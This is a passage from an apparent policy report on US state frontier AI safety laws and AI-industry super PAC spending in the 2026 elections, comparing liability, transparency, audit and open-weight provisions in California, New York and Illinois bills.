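A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give directly to candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the network was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. A few months after the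 launch, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, announced Public First to counter Leading the Future.

The figures below come from CNBC, Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Guardrails Alliance total comes from UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting.

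| Committee | Main known funders | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale, Perplexity | $140 million committed; at least $54 million spent | One national framework with light rules |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million planned | State candidates who favour the industry, including in California, Illinois and Texas |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | $10 million | Candidates for California's legislature |
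| Public First Action and its super PACs | Anthropic ($40 million by August 2026), its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) | $80 million raised by June 2026; more than $63 million spent | Stricter rules; no federal freeze on state laws without adequate safeguards |
| Guardrails Alliance | Current and former OpenAI employees, the investor John O'Farrell | More than $1 million spent | Opposing candidates whom the AI industry backs |

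Totals for Leading the Future vary because some count promises and others count only money received. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* credited Brockman with $50 million, but he gave $25 million and later backed out of giving another $25 million. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported in June that the network had raised a little over $75 million and spent $23.5 million, according to a tally by the research group OpenSecrets. A month later, the network had about $31 million in the bank, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

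Federal filings also don't fully show where the money goes. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, accuses Think Big and American Mission of sending more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations that shared a registration date, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). If the complaint is right, the filings give a reliable total but don't show which firms made the ads and sent the messages.

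Public First Action is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic disclosed its own gift. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the gift on elections. CNBC reported that the first $20 million was for educating the public about AI policy. The condition probably restricts the group's election spending less than it appears to, because using Anthropic's money for education leaves more of its other donations for campaigns. Axios found that Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated committee in a single reporting period.

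Most of this spending is aimed at Congress, whose members don't vote on state bills, but it can still affect state law. A friendly Congress might override state rules, and state legislators who hope to move up to Congress may look at what happened to colleagues who tried. Meta's money threatens state bills more directly because it goes to the people who will vote on them. By August 2026, more than $20 million in AI money had gone to state races, most of it from Meta and Google, according to a tally that Jenkins attributes to the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry. Leading the Future was less active in state races and had endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in eight states, none of them California, New York or Illinois.

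### What the money won

By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won in November, with two races still undecided. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. These figures mainly reflect which races each group entered. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

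*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races with a result by 4 November. That count includes the crypto industry, which spent much more, so it doesn't show how AI super PACs did on their own. But *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. The biggest bet was on Senator Darline Graham. A new committee with close links to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her race in the final weeks, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler), and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Democrats did very well across the country, so her defeat may have had little to do with AI.

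Winning candidates don't always do what their backers hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida. He then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Public First had also run ads for him.

### Alex Bores in New York

Bores ran for an open seat in Congress in New York's 12th district, a safely Democratic district in Manhattan where the June primary would in effect choose the winner. Think Big spent just over $8 million against him, according to Scripps News' review of federal records in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future's first television ad against him said that his law would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. The ad also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto entrepreneur, were backing Bores,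 which Popular Information judged inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement whose groups Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest.

Committees that favour regulation spent more than twice as much to help him. Jenkins put the total at nearly $19 million from three committees, including $13 million from Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC and $285,000 from Guardrails Alliance. NDTV Profit gives Public First's share as $15 million, but the lower figure fits better with federal filings, in which Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First had together spent $21.3 million on the race. Subtracting Leading the Future's spending leaves about $13 million for Public First.

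Micah Lasher won on 23 June with about 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 34%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Hochul and the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler supported Lasher, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with $10 million. Rogelberg reported that Lasher had been expected to win. On election night Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them, then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

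Leading the Future campaigned against Bores and he lost, but the winner was no friendlier to the group. Public First spent far more supporting Bores, and the fight made him much better known. His loss is some evidence that heavy support from one set of AI donors can't save a candidate from attacks by another. But he faced a favourite backed by the party's leading figures, so his loss is weak evidence that the attacks beat him.

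### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Sponsoring frontier AI bills does not seem to be enough to draw an attack from Leading the Future. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was running for the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi was giving up, and published accounts of the group's largest campaigns do not include one against him. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News.

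With about half the ballots counted in the June primary, Wiener led Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, by 41.3% to 28.6%, according to SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (2026). Both were Democrats, but California's rules send the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party. Chan conceded on 4 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Wiener led by 55% to 44% with 57% of the vote counted, and Chan expected the gap to narrow, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

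AI was a side issue in this race. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047, but when she endorsed Chan she praised Chan's record on health care, education and labour. Organised labour also backed Chan, although several unions had supported Wiener's frontier bills. Wiener was better known for his work on housing and transgender rights. His victory shows that a legislator who wrote the country's best-known AI safety bills can win a seat in Congress, at least in San Francisco, against an opponent to his left and with outside money supporting him.

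### Doug Fiefia in Utah

The White House opposed the frontier bill by Fiefia, a Republican, before it died in the Utah Senate. On 23 June 2026 he beat a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, gave local reasons for McCay's loss to Fiefia in KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026). Some voters resented McCay's part in designing a new state flag, and Fiefia was young, energetic and already popular in part of the same territory. The result may therefore not have been a rebuke to the White House. Utah's Senate president also lost his primary that night over a data centre project, but Cann tied only that defeat to data centres. Opponents of a large building that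 uses power and water nearby may have no view on catastrophic risk.

Campaign money does little to explain this contest. The two big AI networks put more than $1.3 million into Utah's June primaries, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026), but they spent it on races for Congress, and Fiefia was running for the state Senate.

### Can election spending deter sponsors?

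Leading the Future's spending may be aimed more at other politicians than at voters. Kovacevich described its message as a warning that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Public First, by contrast, signals that it will help anyone who leads such a push. Researchers at the Tech Oversight Project catalogued more than 175 of the ads and found that most did not mention AI as a campaign issue. This fits the idea that the ads are meant to show politicians that a committee can hurt or help a candidate, since any subject that works can serve that purpose. Ads meant to change minds about AI would presumably discuss it.

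Three election results can't measure this kind of deterrence. If it works, it leads legislators not to introduce a bill or to remove its strongest clause, and those decisions don't appear in election results. All three sponsors had also chosen to seek higher office, so they were more confident than most. Only Bores is known to have faced a multimillion-dollar attack from the industry.

Sponsoring a frontier bill does not necessarily end a legislator's career. Two of the three sponsors won, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, who made the law central to his campaign for Congress. A cautious legislator might still be deterred because the one candidate under heavy attack lost, without considering whether he would have lost anyway.

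Votes on bills are better evidence than election results of whether campaign spending deters legislators. The Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it in May 2026, after Leading the Future had been attacking Bores for months. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic gave members some reassurance. But the bill also contained the independent audits that California had dropped, and legislators kept them despite objections from TechNet and the American Innovators Network. If the campaign against Bores worried legislators in Springfield, it didn't worry them enough to affect the vote. A stronger test would be a bill that imposed real liability on developers, introduced by a legislator who planned to run for Congress.

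The threat may also have become less believable. Brockman dropped his planned second donation amid protests from OpenAI employees after the Bores race, and Conway said through a spokesperson in mid-October that he would not give again. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded after the June primaries that candidates who favour AI safety rules were far from silenced. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, argued after the election that members of Congress would fear voters more than the industry's money. The NBC exit poll offers some support for this, since two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

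He may overrate how much those voters care. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th, though it had risen faster than any other issue. A politician can therefore take an unpopular position on AI without losing many votes, and an opponent of regulation can still damage a bill's sponsor with an ad about something else. Leading the Future has said it will continue in the 2028 campaign.

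### Do companies back regulation to burden their rivals?

Companies that support regulation have long been suspected of doing so because they can afford to comply and their competitors can't. Supporting a rule for that reason is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends the rules to its own advantage. The argument applies to Anthropic only if the laws impose costs large enough to matter, those costs fall harder on its rivals, and Anthropic supports the laws for that reason.

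The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, the rivals critics usually have in mind, from the full framework and the audit. Earlier drafts would have better suited anyone who wanted to use these laws to hold back small competitors. California raised its threshold fivefold, to $500 million, while SB 53 was before the legislature, and New York's amendments replaced criteria based on training costs, which might have caught more companies, with the same $500 million revenue test.

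Kudon replies that $500 million in revenue is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. He is right that more companies will reach that threshold over time, but those that do can afford to comply. Even if compliance cost $5 million a year, which is a high guess for what is mostly paperwork and an audit, it would take about 1% of revenue from a company just over the threshold. His point about small firms that adapt large models is more serious, and legislators could address it by stating that adapting a model doesn't make a small company its developer.

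The argument is more plausible for large rivals, but not for all of them. Google and Meta are far bigger than Anthropic, so a fixed cost is a smaller share of their revenue than of Anthropic's. The law would most affect a large developer with no safety programme, and Anthropic might well gain from that. But changing the conduct of such developers is the purpose of the law.

The critics' case also has a tension, because it is hard to argue both that SB 53 is too weak to matter and that it protects Anthropic from competition. If the law requires as little as its own sponsors told senators, it can't be much of a barrier to anyone. Audits make the claim about protection from competition a little more plausible in Illinois than in California.

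Motive is the hardest premise to test, because a company that sincerely worries about catastrophic risk and one that wants to burden its rivals would both endorse SB 53. Anthropic was only tentative about SB 1047, the bill that would have burdened rivals most. This is some evidence that it was not trying to hurt them, but it is at least as consistent with wanting rules that Anthropic itself could live with. Anthropic also has more to disclose than a weaker competitor would. It said that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public, and these laws require developers to report on such models.

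San Francisco Public Press made a different charge of capture, which has better evidence behind it. It argued that the industry as a whole got the laws it preferred by weakening California's bill and then having New York copy it. The industry-friendly provisions in the two texts match by about 95%, by its estimate. On this account, the problem is that the rules put little burden on any company, large or small. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, otherwise welcomed SB 315 but had a related worry that modest standards could "get locked in as the long-term norm". The main evidence against this so far is Illinois, where legislators started from the California text and made it stricter.

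## Open-source developers and academic critics

Legislators could discount criticism of SB 1047 from investors and trade associations more easily than criticism from academics and open-source developers. The academics and developers worried mainly about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Meta's Llama family is a well-known example. Meta told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that Llama 3 had reached 20 million downloads about four months after its release. People often call such models open source, though many come with legal limits on their use that ordinary open-source software lacks.

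A company that runs a model only on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or switch the model off. It can't do any of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded. The person who downloads the copy can also fine-tune it (train it further on extra data), which may add abilities or remove safeguards. SB 1047 used the term "derivatives" for copies and altered versions of a regulated model. Rules written for a company that controls its product fit downloadable models badly, because they either require something the developer can't do or stop applying once the model is released.

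### The shutdown duty

Early versions of SB 1047 set requirements that were nearly impossible to meet. A draft summarised by LegiPlex required developers to be able to shut a model down unless they had first made a "positive safety determination", meaning that they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after fine-tuning.

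The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and research bodies, explained in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* why neither route would work for open weights. It pointed out that a developer can't shut down a copy that a stranger has downloaded, and can't promise before training a model that nobody will later fine-tune something dangerous into it. The coalition conceded that no open model had yet used 10^26 operations, but it expected the bill to freeze open development at its 2024 level. It was right about that draft, and it asked only that, if the bill kept its structure, duties stop where the developer's control stops.

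Wiener accepted this point on the shutdown requirement. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a "full shutdown" as halting training and halting the models and derivatives that the developer controls, so it does not cover downloaded copies.

The best-known attack on the "kill switch" came after Wiener had made this change. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, an essay published in Fortune on 6 August, that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might delete. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement no longer applied once a model had left its developer's control. Wiener had told Vox much the same, but Time reported that some critics still believed open models would need a kill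 switch.

Li's worry about deletion had slightly more basis than these replies suggest. Until it was amended on 15 August, the bill listed shutdown and deletion among the remedies a court could order, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. It is hard to see how an order against Meta would have reached copies on other people's machines, but a cautious start-up might not have wanted to take the risk. The final text also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's machines. That duty applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a regulated model, so it would have affected few people who build on open weights.

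### Who answers for a modified model

If someone fine-tunes a model and the result helps cause a catastrophe, lawmakers have to decide whether the original developer, the person who modified the model, or both should be responsible. Holding only the original developer responsible discourages open release. But if only the modifier is responsible, a company can publish a model that anyone can easily make dangerous, and the modifier may be impossible to find.

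SB 1047 based responsibility for a fine-tuned model on how much computation the fine-tuning used. Under the July version, a copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3×10^25 operations remained a derivative of the original model, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that a planned state body, the Frontier Model Division, could change the threshold as it liked. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he warned that even small teams might then have to hire auditors.

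The August amendments abolished that body and set a cost threshold that no agency could change. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not count as a developer. Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, adds that only a person's own fine-tuning would count toward the $10 million, which matters because people who download a model often can't tell how much fine-tuning it has already had. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching the computing threshold of 3×10^25 would cost about $30 million, so the $10 million threshold would have mattered mainly if computing became cheaper or the state lowered the computing threshold.

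The final text would have sorted the cases this way until 2027, when a state agency could reset the computing threshold:

| What someone does with a regulated model | Status of the result | Who bears the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged, or combines it with other software | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for less than $10 million | Unclear | Original developer, for risks it should have tested for; the fine-tuner has none |
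| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million but with less than 3×10^25 operations | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million and with at least 3×10^25 operations | New regulated model | The fine-tuner, as its developer |

The second row is unclear because of an apparent drafting error. The definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a copy whose safeguards were cheaply removed, which is probably the case that most worried the bill's supporters. The original developer would still have had to test for this danger, since its safety protocol had to address later modifications of any size.

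### What the amendments left unanswered

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) sent Wiener a joint letter a week before the August amendments. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models. They asked what "reasonable assurance" of safety meant and compared the bill to holding a word processor's developer responsible for a ransom note. Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury law, and listed factors for judging it. He also removed the penalty of perjury that had alarmed Ng.

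Ng's worry about juries still applied. A developer might take precautions that seem sensible at release, and a jury might find them unreasonable years later, when views of AI have changed. Negligence law generally creates this risk, and companies in other dangerous industries already operate under it. It is harder on open-weight developers, who can't fix copies that others already hold.

The final text narrowed the shutdown duty but still forbade a developer to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model *or a derivative* would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Li was wrong to imply that the original developer would be liable for any misuse, because the state would have had to show a breach of the bill, and harm counted only if the developer's model had materially contributed to it. But a developer of open weights would have had to consider what strangers might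 do with its model while it could still withhold the model.

Bengio answered Li in Fortune nine days after her essay, in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), and did not deny this. He described an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse images on a large scale, against the developer's terms of use, and that nobody could now withdraw. He wrote that developers of open models far more advanced than those of 2024 should have to do more to comply than add a line to their terms of service. Wiener defended the bill more gently, arguing that it encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the open community, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

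No amendment could have removed the underlying disagreement. Critics thought the bill would discourage some open releases, and Bengio thought a few of them should be discouraged. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told Wiener in a letter that developers would stop releasing open models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She noted that Meta had recently withheld advanced models from Europe because of the rules there, and she cited a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open weights for the time being. That report is good evidence about the models that existed then, but weaker evidence about SB 1047, which would have applied to more powerful ones.

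Mozilla stayed opposed after the bill passed. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla welcomed many of the changes but complained that nothing required the state to relax the computing thresholds as AI proved safe. This objection was weaker than its earlier ones, because the bill required an agency to update the thresholds every year in light of the science, and the dollar minimums would have exempted small developers whatever the agency did.

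Ng and the AI Alliance also objected more broadly that a law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the technology alone. Accepting this objection would have meant writing a different bill. Regulating only harmful uses also deals poorly with a person who uses an open model to build a weapon, since that use is already illegal and punishing the person afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

### Why the opposition persuaded people

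Academics seem to have less to gain from opposing a bill than companies protecting their profits. Li wrote that computer science students need open models to study and that universities already have far less data and computing power than large companies. She admitted that academic models fell below the bill's thresholds, but said that this would change if governments invested properly in universities. A model would have had to use more than $100 million of computing to meet the thresholds, so her argument was about what would happen if universities got the funding she hoped for.

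University researchers also led a petition, the *Open Letter* (Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024), asking Newsom to veto the bill. By mid-September the list of signatories had 228 entries, at least four of them duplicates, and most signatories came from companies. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley wrote that the bill would kill the open development that AI research, including safety research, depends on. Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked Newsom not to "make people scared to develop and release open source models". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also signed, but without a published comment.

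Other opponents soon relied on this authority. CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* promoted Li's essay the day after it appeared. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi and eight other members of Congress sided with Li. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that the bill would deter small firms from using open models to compete with larger ones. Investors could make the same case for developers who had no lobbyists. Y Combinator's letter against the bill also criticised the kill switch and had the support of about 140 start-ups, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

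Some of the academics had more at stake than their titles suggested. Lovely, in *With Newsom’s veto, Big Tech beats democracy*, pointed out that Li had founded a billion-dollar start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and that neither Fortune nor the congressional statements mentioned it. LeCun signed as a professor at New York University while he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia co-founded Databricks, which had released an open-weight model of its own. IBM and Meta had launched the AI Alliance. None of this makes their arguments wrong, and the AI Alliance's point about shutdown was plainly correct. It does mean that a legislator who took them for disinterested witnesses was partly mistaken. (Wiener's side managed its messengers as well: his office helped to arrange Bengio's essay.)

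Academics also disagreed with one another. Bengio and Hinton, with law professor Lawrence Lessig and computer scientist Stuart Russell, had called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in a *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Signatories of another letter, the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, held differing views of the bill and its risks but all wanted Newsom to sign it. The split among famous scientists probably gave legislators who couldn't judge the technical claims enough reason to hesitate, which helped opponents more than supporters.

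### How later laws reduced the conflict

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 require little that depends on controlling a model after its release, and none of them requires a shutdown capability. A company that publishes weights can write a safety framework, test a model and report the results, as a company with a closed model can. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* suggests that SB 53 may have been more popular than SB 1047 because it was less severe and focused on the largest companies.

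The revenue threshold spares start-ups the heaviest duties, but it may not spare a rich private university, whose income can be well above $500 million. New York therefore exempted accredited universities engaged in academic research. In California, universities rely on the computing threshold, which their models are unlikely to reach.

CalCompute, the bill's public computing project, addressed the complaint that academics can't afford the machines that large companies use. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face praised it in the same letter in which they criticised the rest of the bill, and Lofgren supported it too. Wiener's August amendments moved the project towards the University of California. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 made it depend on a later vote to fund it, so the concession committed no money and would help researchers only if that vote passed.

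SB 53 revived the problem of derivative models in a milder form by dropping SB 1047's $10 million floor for fine-tuning. This leaves open the question Jeremy Kudon raised in Illinois about small firms that adapt large models. Restoring the floor would settle it with almost no loss of safety, since the original developer would keep its own duties.

Trade groups, not open-weight developers, led the known opposition to the Illinois audits. Publishing weights alone shouldn't make an audit a problem for a developer, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and doesn't need access to downloaded copies. Incident reporting fits open models less well. A company can see someone planning an attack with a model on its own servers, but if they use a downloaded copy, it may learn of the attack only from the police or the news.

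## Liability-based and transparency-based designs compared

Anyone harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer for negligence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act preserve this right by stating that they do not limit remedies under existing law. Frontier bills differ mainly in what they add to it, though early versions of two bills, SB 813 in California and SB 3444 in Illinois, would have taken part of it away.

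### Ordinary negligence law

A person who sues an AI developer for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and so caused a kind of harm for which courts award money. American courts have hardly tested how these rules apply to AI developers, least of all in cases of catastrophic harm.

Several steps in a liability lawsuit would be difficult. Courts often hesitate to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime unless the company could have foreseen it. Victims of a cyberattack may not know which model the attackers used, let alone who built it. Courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a port with wrecked equipment has a much better claim than a shop whose deliveries arrive late.

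In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test of reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than P × L, where L is the size of the loss and P is its probability. Economists usually define P instead as how much the precaution lowers that probability.

Suppose better security for a model's weights would cost $20 million and cut the chance of a $1.2 billion attack from 3% to 1%. The expected benefit is 2% of $1.2 billion, or $24 million, so a reasonable developer would buy the security. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage it carelessly causes also saves money by buying it, which is how liability is supposed to deter carelessness.

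The incentive weakens if the developer expects to pay less than the full damage. If it would go bankrupt after paying $500 million, the security is worth only $10 million to it. If it could pay in full but victims would win only half of their lawsuits, the security is worth $12 million. In both cases the developer would save money by skipping the security, even though skipping it would be careless.

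Courts can make up for the cases that victims lose by awarding more than the actual loss in the cases that victims win. In the second example, an award of $2.4 billion would restore the full incentive. But a company can't pay more than it owns, however large the award. This limit is a standard argument for regulating some dangers in advance, and it applies well to AI because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns.

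### SB 1047: reasonable care by statute

SB 1047 would have required developers by statute to take reasonable care before any harm occurred. Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer had to secure a model before training it, taking expert, well-funded attackers into account. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let an outsider repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable, which would have helped victims find out whose model had harmed them.

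A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance that assessed, among other things, the risk that the developer's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

The bill defined "critical harm" more broadly than later laws defined "catastrophic risk." Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A cyberattack carried out by people counted if the model gave them precise instructions.

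Only the attorney general could sue under the bill for a developer's breach of these safety duties. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages for especially bad conduct, and an injunction ordering the developer to take or stop an action. The bill gave victims no new right to sue but preserved their existing rights, and it barred developers from using their terms of service to pass liability on to customers.

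Under the bill, the attorney general could seek the large penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that had a careless protocol but no incident risked an injunction, not a fine.

Supporters can argue that this design spares legislators from guessing which precautions will matter in five years. Developers know their models best, and a general duty of care makes them use that knowledge. The main objection, raised by Andrew Ng, is that a developer can't tell in advance what a jury will call reasonable. SB 1047 listed factors that would have helped, such as how a developer's protocol compared with those of its peers, but none was conclusive, so a court could still have found a whole industry careless.

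Ordinary negligence law already creates much of that uncertainty. The bill would have added a public enforcer with the staff to bring difficult cases, and penalties on top of compensation. Both additions give developers good reason to dislike the bill, but they have little to do with predictability.

### The original RAISE Act: a ban on unreasonable risk

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version both chambers passed that June, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban, but New York's allowed fines for violations even if no harm had occurred, of up to $10 million for the first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. The state attorney general could also seek an injunction to stop a release.

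The Act set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Harm inflicted by someone else counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer that protected its model weights poorly might meet that test, but one that lost them to a highly skilled and unexpected attack probably would not.

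New York legislators also tried to cover smaller models made by knowledge distillation, which means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The Act applied to a distilled model if a large developer made it and the computing power cost more than $5 million. The later laws have no such rule, so they cover a distilled model only if it exceeds the general threshold of 10^26 operations.

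A ban can prevent harm that no later payment could remedy, but someone has to decide which risks are unreasonable before there is any harm to examine. *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, objected that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion over that decision. This overstates the power, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a court. But a developer facing a lawsuit just before a release may well delay it even if it expects to win, so the attorney general's opinion would have carried great weight in practice.

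### SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act: publication and reporting

Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act prohibits a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to review its safety framework every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights, uses outside testers and manages risks from models it uses internally.

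If a developer wrote a framework that ruled out releasing certain models, SB 53 would require it to keep that promise, but a developer could limit its obligations by making vaguer promises. Legislators included a statement that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but they attached no duty to it.

The report on each new model covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

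Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York lawmakers later copied most of California's design. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law-firm briefing, describes the two states' frameworks and release reports as identical, although New York's text also requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". The deadlines for incident reports differ more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another legal briefing, gives them as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

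The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that names their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. A developer without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or only $365,000 a year.

The office's power to make rules may matter more. The office can consider requiring further reports and publications if they would promote safety and transparency. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. New York may therefore be able to close some gaps in its law without another legislative vote, though a developer could challenge a rule that went well beyond the statute.

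### Penalties and employees' lawsuits

The amended RAISE Act matches SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation but allows up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois uses the same two figures as New York, according to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. The Daily Herald gives only the $3 million figure for Illinois.

In California and New York, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk also breaks the law, but the penalty clauses don't cover it. Other state laws might cover it. This gap is strange, because a small company can also lose control of a powerful model.

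Private citizens can't sue for a breach of the New York or Illinois laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that California's law has no equally explicit bar, though only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties. California also lets covered employees sue over retaliation. An employee who was dismissed, for example, must show that a protected report was a contributing factor. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees who win can recover legal fees.

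New York's frontier law has no whistleblower provisions. California, under SB 53, and Illinois both require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and inform directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine mistakenly describes these Illinois requirements as going beyond California's.

### Audits in Illinois and Massachusetts

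*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and publication rules, including the duty to follow its own framework.

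In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy in the same ways. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a security failure may therefore know less than the auditor the developer pays. California's SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted report.

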